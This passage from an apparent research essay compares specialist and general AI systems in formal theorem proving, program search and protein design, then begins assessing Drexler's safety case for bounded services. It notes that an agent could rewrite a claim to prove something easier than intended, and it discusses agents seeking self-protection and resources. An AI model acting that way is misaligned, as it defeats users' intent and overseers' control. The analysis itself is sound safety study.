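Changing the prover made little difference. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reasoner, the hybrid solved two fewer of 244 problems when it used the much smaller prover, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash it did slightly better with the smaller prover than with the larger one. Changing the reasoner mattered far more. On PutnamBench, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, cut the score from 462 to 88. Goedel-Prover-V2 had solved 86 problems without any reasoner, so the splitting and looking up in the weaker hybrid raised the score by only two.

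Without library search, the same system's score on MiniF2F fell from 99.2% to 97.9%, and its reasoner used an average of 4.0 million tokens instead of 2.3 million on problems that needed splitting. Splitting was the most valuable step. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved about 75% of MiniF2F in four direct attempts, and two levels of splitting raised this to 98%.

These swaps exchange one specialist prover for another, so they leave open whether Hilbert needed a specialist prover at all. A comparison with other systems suggests an answer. When Gemini 2.5 Pro simply wrote whole proofs, it solved 49.1% of MiniF2F within 16,384 attempts. Delta Prover, another 2025 system, had the same model split problems and repair its errors without a specialist prover, and it solved 95.9%. Goedel-Prover-V2 alone solved 92.2% within 8,192 attempts. The Shapley value then gives two quite different divisions of Hilbert's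 99.2%:

| How the general model works when it is alone | Its score | General model's share | Prover's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes whole proofs | 49.1% | 28 points | 71 points |
| Splits problems and repairs errors | 95.9% | 51 points | 48 points |

The shares are rough because the budgets differ. Still, the prover's share of the credit falls by a third, because the general model could do much of the work attributed to the prover in 2025 if it had a better harness.

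### Coding agents with Lean attached

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Numina-Lean-Agent*, dropped the specialist prover. They gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, access to Lean and tools for searching its library. They also added an "informal prover", in which one copy of Gemini 3 Pro writes a proof in prose and another criticises it, for up to 20 rounds. Another tool let the agent consult other general models. None of these models was trained specially for Lean.

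The researchers tested the agent on the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, without internet search. It solved 4 without the informal prover and 11 with it. It solved the last problem, A5, only when a separate copy of the agent worked on the hardest step alone, starting from a hint by GPT-5.2. Liu and colleagues thought the agent had been losing track of its instructions as its history grew. The agent solved another problem, B4, within 5 rounds of revising a proof in response to criticism, while 10 fresh attempts all failed.

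Moalla and colleagues later repeated the test with h1, which prescribes much less of how the model works. The model chooses its own approach and edits a Lean file, and after every edit Lean reports the errors and whatever remains to be proved. When the model submits a proof, a separate program compares it with the original statement. If the program rejects the proof, a language model condenses the history into notes and the work resumes, because the model is not allowed to give up.

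| System | What writes the Lean proofs | Solved, of 12 | Reported time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle (Harmonic) | A specialist prover | 10 | 20 hours |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 (ByteDance) | A specialist prover | 11 | 36 hours |
| AxiomProver (Axiom Math) | An ensemble of agents | 12 | 43 hours |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Claude Opus 4.5, with help from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 | 12 | 65 hours, budget of about $1,800 |
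| h1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | $1,429 |
| h1 | GPT-5.2 | 12 | $565 |

The hours are the sum of each system's times on the problems it solved, and they don't account for how much hardware ran in parallel. Numina's agent worked sequentially and spent 34 of its 65 hours on A5. It took 31 hours on the other eleven problems, less than Seed-Prover 1.5 took on the same eleven. GPT-5.2 in h1 solved A5 for $81.52, without the separate copy or the hint, whereas Numina had budgeted about $1,000.

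Twelve problems are a small sample, but the same change appears on PutnamBench, which is larger. The first five rows of the next table come from the January 2026 leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), and the last two come from Moalla and colleagues.

| System | What searches for the proof | Solved, of 672 | Effort per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, limited to ten tool calls | General model | 28 | One attempt |
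| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Specialist prover | 86 | 184 attempts |
| Hilbert | Both | 462 | 1,840 attempts on average |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Specialist prover | 581 | 10 days on one H20 chip |
| Aleph Prover, highest budget | Developer's own system | 668 | $68 on average |
| h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | General model | 598 | $1.08 |
| h1 with GPT-5.5, retrying two failures | General model | 672 | $17.86 |

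In this record, specialists led in 2025, hybrids overtook the open specialists late that year, and general models with a plain connection to Lean reached the top in 2026. The test is now too easy to separate the best systems. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists five systems reported in August and September to have solved all 672 problems.

General models may have seen published solutions to old Putnam problems in training, and Moalla and colleagues acknowledged that they could not measure this. For the 2025 Putnam and the 2026 IMO, they used models that predate the contests, and those models still solved every problem.

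Harder problem sets allow a more direct comparison with specialist provers. FC100-solved contains 100 research conjectures with known solutions in prose. AlphaProof had solved 50 of them. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open model, matched that in h1 at an estimated cap of 30 cents per problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78. FATE-X contains 100 algebra problems at or above doctoral qualifying exam level. The specialist prover Leanstral 1.5 had solved 34 of these, while DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 43 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90.

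These comparisons give the general models an advantage, because their developers have spent far more on training them than anyone has spent on a specialist prover, and some of the provers are older. The results therefore show that specialist provers have fallen behind the best available alternative, but not that specialised training is useless, because a prover trained from one of the newest general models might do better still.

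Many of the rivals that h1 beat were elaborate workflows built around general models, so those comparisons test harnesses and give little evidence about specialist provers. For example, Goedel-Architect plans a set of smaller theorems and assigns agents to prove them. With the same DeepSeek model as h1, it solved 597 PutnamBench problems in its best run of four, at an estimated $1.47 each, while h1 solved 598 at $1.08 each. Moalla and colleagues read this as a case of Sutton's bitter lesson.

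But the connection to Lean mattered a great deal. In AxProverBase, another simple harness, the model rewrites the whole proof after each round of feedback. With Gemini 3 Flash and the same $20 limit, it solved 18 of 100 Putnam problems, while h1 solved 69. Of AxProverBase's failed compilations, 42.2% stopped at an invalid library import, which h1 prevents by loading the whole library in advance. Persistence mattered too. On FATE-X, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63 problems in ordinary Claude Code, 73 when Moalla and colleagues gave it their Lean tools and prompt, and 83 in h1, where the model could not stop early.

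### Open problems

AlphaProof Nexus is DeepMind's attempt to use this kind of system on unsolved mathematics. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues use formal proofs because language models reason well but unreliably. The full system keeps a changing population of proof outlines. Language models rate the outlines while several provers, including AlphaProof, try to fill the gaps in parallel. A "basic" version runs a single general model in a loop with Lean. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that the basic version could outdo the full system at the same cost if it made enough separate attempts.

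Moalla and colleagues ran h1 with the same general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six open problems from the collection that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. On the five that all the systems could solve, they reported:

| System | Success rate | Average cost when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Full AlphaProof Nexus | 76% | $317 |
| Basic version, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| h1, one long attempt | 82.5% | $121 |

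These costs leave out problems on which every attempt in a group failed. When Moalla and colleagues included h1's failures, its average cost rose to $138. On these five problems, adding AlphaProof and the machinery around it to a general model raised the cost without raising the success rate.

They also gave GPT-5.6 Sol 236 targets listed as open in Formal Conjectures, a public collection, and it settled eight, or about 3%. One of the eight concerns colouring the whole numbers from 1 to N red or blue. Let W(k) be the smallest N at which every colouring contains k evenly spaced numbers of the same colour. GPT-5.6 Sol proved that W(k)/2^k has no upper limit. The success rate is low, but a program has checked each proof.

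OpenAI published more results, but they were checked less uniformly. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal version of Astra. Finding the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 in total at GPT-5.6 Sol prices. People prepared the manuscripts with the same model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean version of each argument. The same general model therefore did both the research and the translation into Lean, which Gemini had done for AlphaProof.

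On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased general model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites Scientific American as reporting that nearly all the results came from one agent responding to one prompt. OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September needed about 10,000 agents, which exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours, so a single general agent is still not enough for every problem.

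### What a Lean proof does and doesn't certify

About a third of the October results came with formal proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release had not endorsed the findings, which include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reported that OpenAI has promised more formal versions. Until those appear, the other results depend on expert readers to check them, as the 2025 Olympiad proofs did.

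Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not match the intended theorem. While working through the Formal Conjectures collection, h1 returned a short disproof of the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman had proved two decades earlier. The formal version was false because it left out a hypothesis. Moalla and colleagues found several more such mistakes, and the collection's maintainers have since corrected most of them.

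A capable agent can also change the statement it is asked to prove. When Liu and colleagues used their agent to formalize a recent paper on the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, it found that some intermediate statements were false and rewrote them. This is more useful than the older approach of trying to prove both a statement and its opposite, and it helped the agent and two human experts write more than 8,000 lines of Lean in under two weeks. But an agent that is allowed to rewrite a claim could prove an easier one than its user wanted. For this reason, h1 uses SafeVerify, a program that compares the finished proof with the original statement and rejects extra assumptions and unfinished steps. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) cites two more checking programs. Comparator checks a solution against a trusted statement, and nanoda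 rechecks Lean proofs independently of Lean.

None of these programs can check whether a result is new. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of the ten August results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly, a criticism that would apply even if the Lean versions were entirely correct.

Formalization has become much faster and apparently more accurate. Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 Meta claimed to have formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, though with many errors. In September, a large group of Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts accepted the result. By November, Anthropic's researchers said they could repeat it in 30 hours. Axiom Math then formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and reported finding 96 minor errors in 47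 published papers. If this continues, the shortage of formal proofs in releases like OpenAI's may be temporary.

### Searching for proofs and checking them

On contest problems, general models went from needing Goedel-Prover or AlphaProof to outscoring specialist provers in little more than a year. These models still submit their proofs to Lean, and several of the newer systems add further checks. On the persistence test, these results therefore support the general-agent picture for programs that search for proofs and the services picture for programs that check them.

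Moalla and colleagues provide the most direct test of this distinction. They compared h1 with specialised systems on 707 benchmark problems and found two that a rival had solved and h1, with a comparable model, had not. The first is the open problem Erdős 125, which the full AlphaProof Nexus system solved. All sixteen of h1's attempts ended because Lean timed out. This is the strongest evidence for a specialist searcher, since AlphaProof was part of the system that solved the problem. But that system also used parallel provers and a changing population of outlines, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

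The other exception, a theorem about groups called BurnsidePrimeDegree, is weaker. MerLean, a system that imposes a fixed plan on a general model, proved it with Claude Opus 4.7, while h1 failed with the newer Opus 4.8. MerLean's advantage came from its workflow, but h1 also proved the theorem after Moalla and colleagues switched it to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Geometry poses a more serious problem for the distinction between searching and checking, because the symbolic engine in AlphaGeometry and its successors finds only valid deductions and so does both at once. The engine's advantage at Olympiad level is probably now its lower cost. The IMO normally includes geometry, and GPT-5.6 Sol proved all six of the 2026 problems in Lean without such an engine for about $8 each, whereas AlphaGeometry 2 solved the 2024 geometry problem in under 30 seconds.

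Some tools help without finding or checking whole proofs. When Moalla and colleagues removed h1's tools for searching the library, inspecting definitions and testing fragments of a proof, its score fell from 69 to 49 on the 100 Putnam problems and from 63 to 49 on FATE-X. Restoring any single search tool, or the tool for testing fragments, recovered most of the loss, so the general model needed some way to look things up but no particular tool.

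Lean also contributes to the search. The model uses Lean's error messages to decide what to try next, and one accepted proof took 1,123 rounds of work and reflection. Some of Lean's tactics find small proofs automatically. The general model chooses the strategy, but saying that it searches and Lean checks understates how much the search depends on Lean's exact and immediate feedback.

General models can take over some of the checking as well. The critic in Numina's informal prover is a general model that judges prose proofs well enough to guide the agent towards a formal one. But Varambally and colleagues noted that such judges still make mistakes without warning, even where they come close to human graders. In Numina's system, a mistake by the critic wastes only time because Lean checks the final proof, but in a manuscript that nobody has formalized, the same mistake could put a false theorem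 into the literature.

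## Which specialist components have stayed outside the general model, and why?

General models have taken over the search for proofs, but Lean still checks them. The evaluator has also stayed separate in program search, where it scores candidate programs written by a general model. In scientific hybrids, language-model agents still call models trained on laboratory data, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold-Multimer.

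### FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to score. One example is the cap set problem, which is to choose as many different lists of n digits as possible, using only the digits 0, 1 and 2, so that no three lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. With n = 4, this is equivalent to laying out as many cards as possible from the game Set with no valid set among them. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to n = 6.

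FunSearch looks for a short program that chooses the lists:

1. A person writes an evaluator, which checks a collection of lists and counts it, and a skeleton program, which adds lists in order of priority and skips any that would break the rule. The function that assigns priorities starts out trivial and treats all lists alike.
2. FunSearch picks two earlier versions of the priority function, favouring high scores and short code. It puts the weaker one first and prompts the language model to write the next version.
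3. The evaluator runs the new function inside the skeleton. FunSearch discards functions that crash, take too long or produce an invalid collection, and stores the rest with their scores.
4. The loop repeats, using about a million samples from the model in all.

The trivial function gives every list the same priority. If the skeleton takes tied lists in counting order, it then selects every list made only of 0s and 1s. In eight dimensions, that gives 2^8 = 256 lists. The best evolved function gave 512, more than anyone had found before.

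The rule for choosing earlier programs balances improving the best ones against trying others. FunSearch groups programs with identical scores into clusters and picks cluster i with probability:

P_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

Here s_i is the cluster's score and T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1, a cluster that is one point ahead of another is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked, and lower temperatures favour high-scoring clusters more strongly. FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs. Every four hours it empties the worse half of these populations and restarts each emptied one with a top program from one of the remaining populations.

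Even so, only four of 140 runs found the 512-list solution. At that rate, someone would need about 100 runs for a 95% chance of finding it at least once.

The language model was Codey, which Google had trained further on code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose it for speed over quality and reported that their results did not depend much on exactly which model they used. They saw it as a source of varied, valid programs "with occasionally interesting ideas".

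FunSearch also improved a practical rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. The usual rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that can hold it. The evolved rules generally do this only when the fit is very tight, because a small leftover gap is unlikely to be filled. On a simulated test with 100,000 items, FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for best fit.

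People provided the evaluator and the skeleton, and they also guided the search. While reading one evolved function for a related problem, the researchers noticed that it treated certain groups of digits symmetrically. They restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which raised a lower bound on the growth rate of cap sets from 2.2184 to 2.2202. The bound was 2.2180 before FunSearch.

### AlphaEvolve

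The general model has a larger role in AlphaEvolve than in its predecessor, FunSearch. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) reports that FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can change whole files with hundreds of lines and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. Larger models improved AlphaEvolve's results but not FunSearch's.

Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices. The school method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49 when applied twice. Methods with fewer steps existed, but they could not be applied repeatedly to larger matrices, which is where the savings build up. AlphaEvolve searched for a better one as follows:

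1. The researchers supplied a standard optimisation program that looks for multiplication methods, and marked the parts that could change. Their evaluator ran each version from several random starting points. It recorded the fewest multiplications reached and how often the program reached that number.
2. A fixed program picked one stored version to improve and several others as inspiration, and put them in a prompt with their scores.
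3. One of two Gemini models proposed edits. The smaller, Gemini 2.0 Flash, supplied many ideas quickly, and Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones.
4. The evaluator tried the edited program on easy cases first and moved on to harder ones only if it did well.
5. The fixed program stored the result and began again.

After 15 successive changes, the program used a different optimiser, added random noise, and penalised values not close to a whole or half number. It found a method with 48 multiplications that works for complex numbers.

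AlphaEvolve improved on the best known methods for multiplying matrices of 14 sizes. DeepMind had earlier built a specialist for this problem, AlphaTensor, which learned by reinforcement learning to find such methods directly. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve's users instead have the language model improve a program that finds the methods. A general model therefore replaced a trained specialist by writing a better specialist program.

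On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. Google also used it on its own systems and measured the results itself. One evolved formula ranks machines for each computing job waiting in Google's data centres, and Novikov and colleagues reported that it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. Another change sped up a key step in training Gemini by 23%, which cut the overall training time by 1%.

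In Novikov and colleagues' ablations on matrix multiplication, the system did worse when it used only a small model, when it received no background on the problem, and when it gave the model the same starting program every time instead of its earlier successful programs. The last two changes also lowered results on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. The researchers reported the results as curves averaged over three runs and concluded that every component mattered significantly.

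### How much does the search program add?

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares evolutionary systems with two much simpler methods. The first samples programs independently from a language model and keeps the best. The second generates a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran successfully, and asks for another batch. Neither method favours high-scoring programs during the search.

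AlphaEvolve is not public, so the researchers ran ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system from Sakana AI, where one of them works. They gave each method $20 per problem and used Gemini 2.5 models throughout. They also included AlphaEvolve's published results for reference, though it probably had a much larger budget.

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Successive batches |
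|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles in a square (sum of radii) | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

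Of the nine problems, successive batches matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six and AlphaEvolve on four. Independent samples matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. The clearest failure was the kissing number problem, but ShinkaEvolve did even worse on it, so AlphaEvolve's lead there may come from its budget or the researchers' hints. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost, so small differences are unreliable.

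They also found that people's choices often mattered more than the search method. When they restated the uncertainty inequality so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's gain over the previous record of 0.3523. With expert hints about circle packing in the prompt, ShinkaEvolve found its best published solution in all three runs, but with a minimal prompt it did so in only one.

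Other studies make the search program look more valuable. *DeltaEvolve* (2026) found that performance collapsed when a system like AlphaEvolve put randomly chosen earlier programs in the prompt, even with their scores attached. Hiding the scores mattered much less as long as the system still chose good programs. This is hard to reconcile with the successive batches, which also used random selection and did well. But the tasks differed, and filtering out programs that fail may be enough selection for a strong model.

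Search also seems to help a weaker model more. *Dynamic Adaptation of the LLM Context for Generating Routines with Coupled Semantics* (2026) reports tests of Qwen2.5-72B on circle packing, using a scale where AlphaEvolve scores about 1.0004. A single answer scored 0.364. Repeatedly improving one solution raised the score to 0.869 after 1,000 evaluations, and OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, reached 0.978 with the same number. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that another search design beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with equal budgets, so the design of the search can matter.

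General models are also taking over part of the search program's job. In AVO, which NVIDIA introduced in March 2026, a full coding agent replaces the single model call. According to the University of Virginia's *Module* on coding agents, the agent can test an edit and find out why the edit is slow before submitting it. But AVO still needs a scoring function, and so do both of Gideoni and colleagues' simple methods.

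Writing that scoring function can take a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Gideoni and colleagues noted that a good formulation or a relevant theorem could determine whether AlphaEvolve improved a bound or got stuck.

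*On the number of symmetric chain decompositions of the minuscule lattices* (2026) reports that one of AlphaEvolve's bounds was weaker than a human result from 2024. The system was sensitive to the scoring function and, without careful setup, tended to settle on programs that worked only for small examples.

Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* describes the system as a specialised agent for search and optimisation problems. Customers supply working code and the metrics to improve. In Drexler's terms, this is a bounded service. The model inside it is general, so most of the specialisation comes from the customer's evaluator and the loop around the model.

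### The Virtual Lab

Few answers in biology can be checked automatically in seconds. To find out whether a designed protein binds to its target, somebody has to make it and test it. Specialist models reduce the number of designs that need testing.

In *The Virtual Lab*, Swanson and colleagues used language-model agents to design nanobodies, small antibody fragments, against new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. One agent acted as principal investigator and led a team of agents with different scientific backgrounds, including a critic. The agents discussed the overall plan in team meetings and worked on specific tasks in individual meetings, while a human researcher gave high-level feedback. *Nature* published the Stanford-based study in July 2025 (Stanford University, 2025).

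The agents designed and implemented the procedure, and three existing programs did the molecular calculations. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, a commentary on the study, describes the steps.

| Step | The agents' part | The specialist's part |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Built the procedure around four known nanobodies | None |
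| Mutations | Chose ESM to judge changes to the nanobodies | ESM, a model trained on protein sequences, evaluated the mutations |
| Structure | Chose AlphaFold-Multimer | AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how each nanobody and the viral protein fit together |
| Refinement | Chose Rosetta | Rosetta, a molecular modelling program, refined the predicted structures |
| Ranking | Combined the results in a weighted score | Supplied the numbers that went into the score |

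The procedure produced 92 designs. Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food*, an account from the laboratory partner, says that the agents had the procedure working within days and that two of the designs showed particular promise in the laboratory. One, a version of the nanobody Nb21 with four mutations, gained binding to the variants JN.1 and KP.3. The other, a version of Ty1 with four mutations, gained binding to JN.1. Many of the other designs could be produced in quantity, which is useful but doesn't show that they would work as treatments.

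The commentary concludes that such systems can autonomously generate and validate therapeutic molecules. This overstates the result, because a person guided the agents, Biohub scientists did the testing, and binding to a viral protein is an early step towards a drug.

We also can't tell how much the agents and the specialists each contributed to the two successes. Researchers would need a second set of designs, made with the same three programs but following a procedure written by human experts, to measure the agents' contribution, and designs from the agents alone to measure the specialists'. The agents probably saved the most time at the start, when a scientist would have had to choose tools from several fields and connect them.

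Specialist models are still the standard tools for predicting protein structures and designing proteins. *Nanobodies in biomedicine*, a 2026 review, names AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold for structure prediction and more than a dozen programs for design, all built for molecules. The review shows what scientists use, which is only indirect evidence of what general models can do. A direct test would have a general model predict a structure from the proteins' sequences alone, without specialist software, and compare the result with a structure measured in a laboratory.

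General models have instead been improving the specialists. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report, describes three examples:

- DeepConsensus is a model that corrects errors in DNA sequencing. After AlphaEvolve modified it, errors in detecting genetic variants fell by 30%.
- For a standard problem in running electricity grids, a specialised neural network went from finding workable solutions 14% of the time to more than 88%.
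- The software company Schrödinger made its machine-learned force fields, which predict the forces between atoms, about four times faster both to train and to run.

The developer selected these successes and reported no failures or comparisons with other methods. They still show a division of labour that neither picture emphasised. Engineers use the general model while building the specialist, which then runs without it.

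### Four conditions for survival

The first condition for a component to stay outside the general model is that its task requires exact results. A general model can repeat its own mistake when it checks its answer, whereas an evaluator that counts the points in a cap set gives the right number every time. General models can write such evaluators, but the finished program is useful because it runs separately from the model. Proof checkers have stayed separate for the same reason.

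Some specialist models have also stayed separate because of their training data. ESM is a language model like those behind chatbots, but it learned from protein sequences instead of ordinary writing. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had measured in laboratories, and articles about proteins contain little of that information. A developer could train a general model on the same measurements, but that would cost money, and there is little reason to do it as long as the general model can call AlphaFold.

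The other two conditions are speed and price per call. Google's scheduler has to rank machines for a constant stream of jobs, so a language model that took several seconds per job would be too slow, even if it ranked the machines better. AlphaEvolve's formula takes only a few arithmetic operations. Chess engines are also fast, and they are free.

Published prices show how large the difference in cost can be. Gideoni and colleagues' $20 budget paid for 500 to 800 rounds of ShinkaEvolve, or 2.5 to 4 cents per round. Suppose a company could spend $20 once to evolve a scheduling rule that then costs almost nothing to run, or pay a general model the same price per call to make every decision. The rule becomes cheaper after:

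$20 ÷ $0.025 = 800 decisions

At 4 cents per call, the rule would recover its $20 cost after 500 decisions. Using the general model for a million decisions would cost $25,000 to $40,000. A scheduling question is much shorter than a program, so the real price per call could be far lower. But even at a hundredth of the price, the rule would pay for itself within 50,000 to 80,000 decisions. The $20 leaves out the cost of writing and running an evaluator. For a real data centre, that would probably cost far more than $20, so the rule would take longer to break even.

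| Component | Conditions it meets | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator in program search | Exactness, speed, price | Every system still needs one |
| AlphaFold-Multimer and ESM | Training data | Agents call them |
| Data-centre scheduling rule | Speed, price | It remains a separate program, but a general model now writes it |
| AlphaTensor | None strongly | AlphaEvolve surpassed it |
| Elaborate evolutionary search | None strongly | Simple sampling often does as well |

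What happened to AlphaTensor fits the conditions. It proposed multiplication methods that another program could check, and it needed no laboratory data. Because it was used to make discoveries, speed and price mattered less than they would for a scheduler that runs all day. But five cases are too few to test the conditions properly, especially since the conditions came from those same cases.

### Should agents use small models for most calls?

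The price argument also applies to language models. Belcak and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, argued that agents should send most of their calls to small specialised models and keep large general models for the hardest ones. They defined a small model as one that can run on an ordinary consumer device quickly enough for one user, which in 2025 included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

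"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" describes an agent as "a heavily instructed and externally choreographed gateway to a language model". Most of the agent's calls to the model are narrow and repetitive, such as reading a command, filling in a form or producing a tool call in a fixed format. A small model trained for that format would make fewer formatting mistakes. The paper estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion.

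They also proposed a way to make the change. A company records its agent's calls, removes private information, groups similar calls, and trains a small model on each group, with 10,000 to 100,000 examples. The small model can learn by imitating the large one's answers. Barnett expected a similar future, in which developers derive cheap specialists from a general model.

Belcak and colleagues work at NVIDIA. They said the views were their own, but their evidence includes NVIDIA's Nemotron-H and Hymba models, and they recommended the company's software for running small models. NVIDIA also sells chips for consumer devices. However, it has an interest in large models too, since they also run on its chips.

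They estimated how many of the calls in three open-source agents small models could handle, but did not test any replacements. If r is the share of calls that move to a small model, k is how many times cheaper that model is, and every call originally costs the same, the cost that remains is:

remaining cost = 1 − r + r/k

| Agent | Purpose | Calls a small model could handle | Cost remaining, 10 times cheaper | Cost remaining, 30 times cheaper |
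|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Imitates a software company | 60% | 46% | 42% |
| Open Operator | Automates workflows | 40% | 64% | 61% |
| Cradle | Operates computer programs | 70% | 37% | 32% |

Making the small model three times cheaper barely changes the total cost, because most of it comes from the calls that stay with the large model. Those calls involve planning and debugging and are probably longer than average, so the real savings would be smaller than the table shows.

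Belcak and colleagues responded to the objection that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation. They argued that further training can close the gap on a narrow task, and that agents already break problems into steps too simple for broad understanding to matter. The second argument depends on complex work dividing cleanly, which Ngo doubted. They accepted another objection as valid but unresolved. A provider can keep one general model busy with everyone's requests, while a specialised model may sit idle between calls, so the model that is cheapest per call could still cost more to own.

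Evidence from working systems is mixed. FunSearch got good results with a small, fast model and did not benefit from larger ones. In simulated homes, a small model with a planner was more reliable than a much larger model working alone. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends small models as the default, on the grounds that coordination and data transfer limit these systems more often than a lack of broad knowledge does.

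AlphaEvolve did worse with only a small model, and Hilbert proved far fewer theorems with a weaker reasoning model. Gideoni and colleagues found that ShinkaEvolve's occasional use of cheaper models did not make it significantly more cost-efficient than their baselines, which used only Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These results suggest that small models do well when something else supplies the plan or an evaluator can discard a million bad guesses, but badly when they have to come up with the idea themselves. MetaGPT's calls include both kinds of task, so an estimate of 60% is plausible but needs testing.

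Belcak and colleagues acknowledged that new agents in 2025 still mostly used large general models. They blamed existing investment in data centres, benchmarks that reward breadth, and a lack of publicity for small models. Companies may also have tried small models and found that the errors cost more than the models saved. For very frequent decisions whose results are easy to score, a company may not need a language model of any size once it has a good rule. Google preferred AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, partly because engineers can read the formula, predict what it will do, and fix it.

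## Do hybrids keep the safety advantages claimed for services?

Most components of a hybrid are neural networks, which engineers cannot read the way they can read AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula. Drexler warned against assuming that such networks would become readable, so his safety case does not depend on it. He argued that developers could control a system of opaque parts by limiting what each part knows, what resources it uses and where its output goes.

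### The advantages Drexler claimed

Writers on superintelligence had warned that an agent with almost any long-term goal would benefit from protecting itself, gathering resources and preventing changes to its goal. Drexler answered that this holds only for goals about the future. Acquiring more computers for next year would not help a translation system, however intelligent, with the sentence it is translating now.

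He also expected optimisation to make bounded systems narrower. If training penalises computing use and side effects, it should remove abilities that the task does not need. Heavily optimised components would then have no spare capacity to plan for world domination.

Developers can also limit the information each component has. A component cannot use or pass on facts that were missing from both its training and its inputs, unless it can infer them. Developers can run a fixed copy of a system for each task, so that it keeps no information from the previous one. Because the components are separate, developers can test each one alone, get competing designs from several systems, and use other systems to look for faults.

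Drexler wrote that these measures reduce but do not solve the problem of controlling advanced agents. Services could help people build dangerous agents or do deliberate harm. A group of linked services might also start to behave like an agent without being designed to.

The racing-car argument does not fit general models. Developers train them on text of every kind and sell them for their breadth, so they face little pressure to remove abilities that one customer's task does not need. For systems with broad knowledge, Drexler relied on his example of the translator, which only turns one string of text into another. Whether this argument applies to a hybrid depends on what happens to the text that the general model returns.

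### Have tools kept general models less capable?

The claim most relevant to hybrids is in section 9.5 of the report. Drexler argued that, "under appropriate optimization pressures", a system trained with access to an efficient outside resource, such as a planner, will not develop the same ability internally. It would then have to use the planner whenever it needed to plan, and people could see it doing so. Developers could limit what the system can do by deciding which resources to supply.

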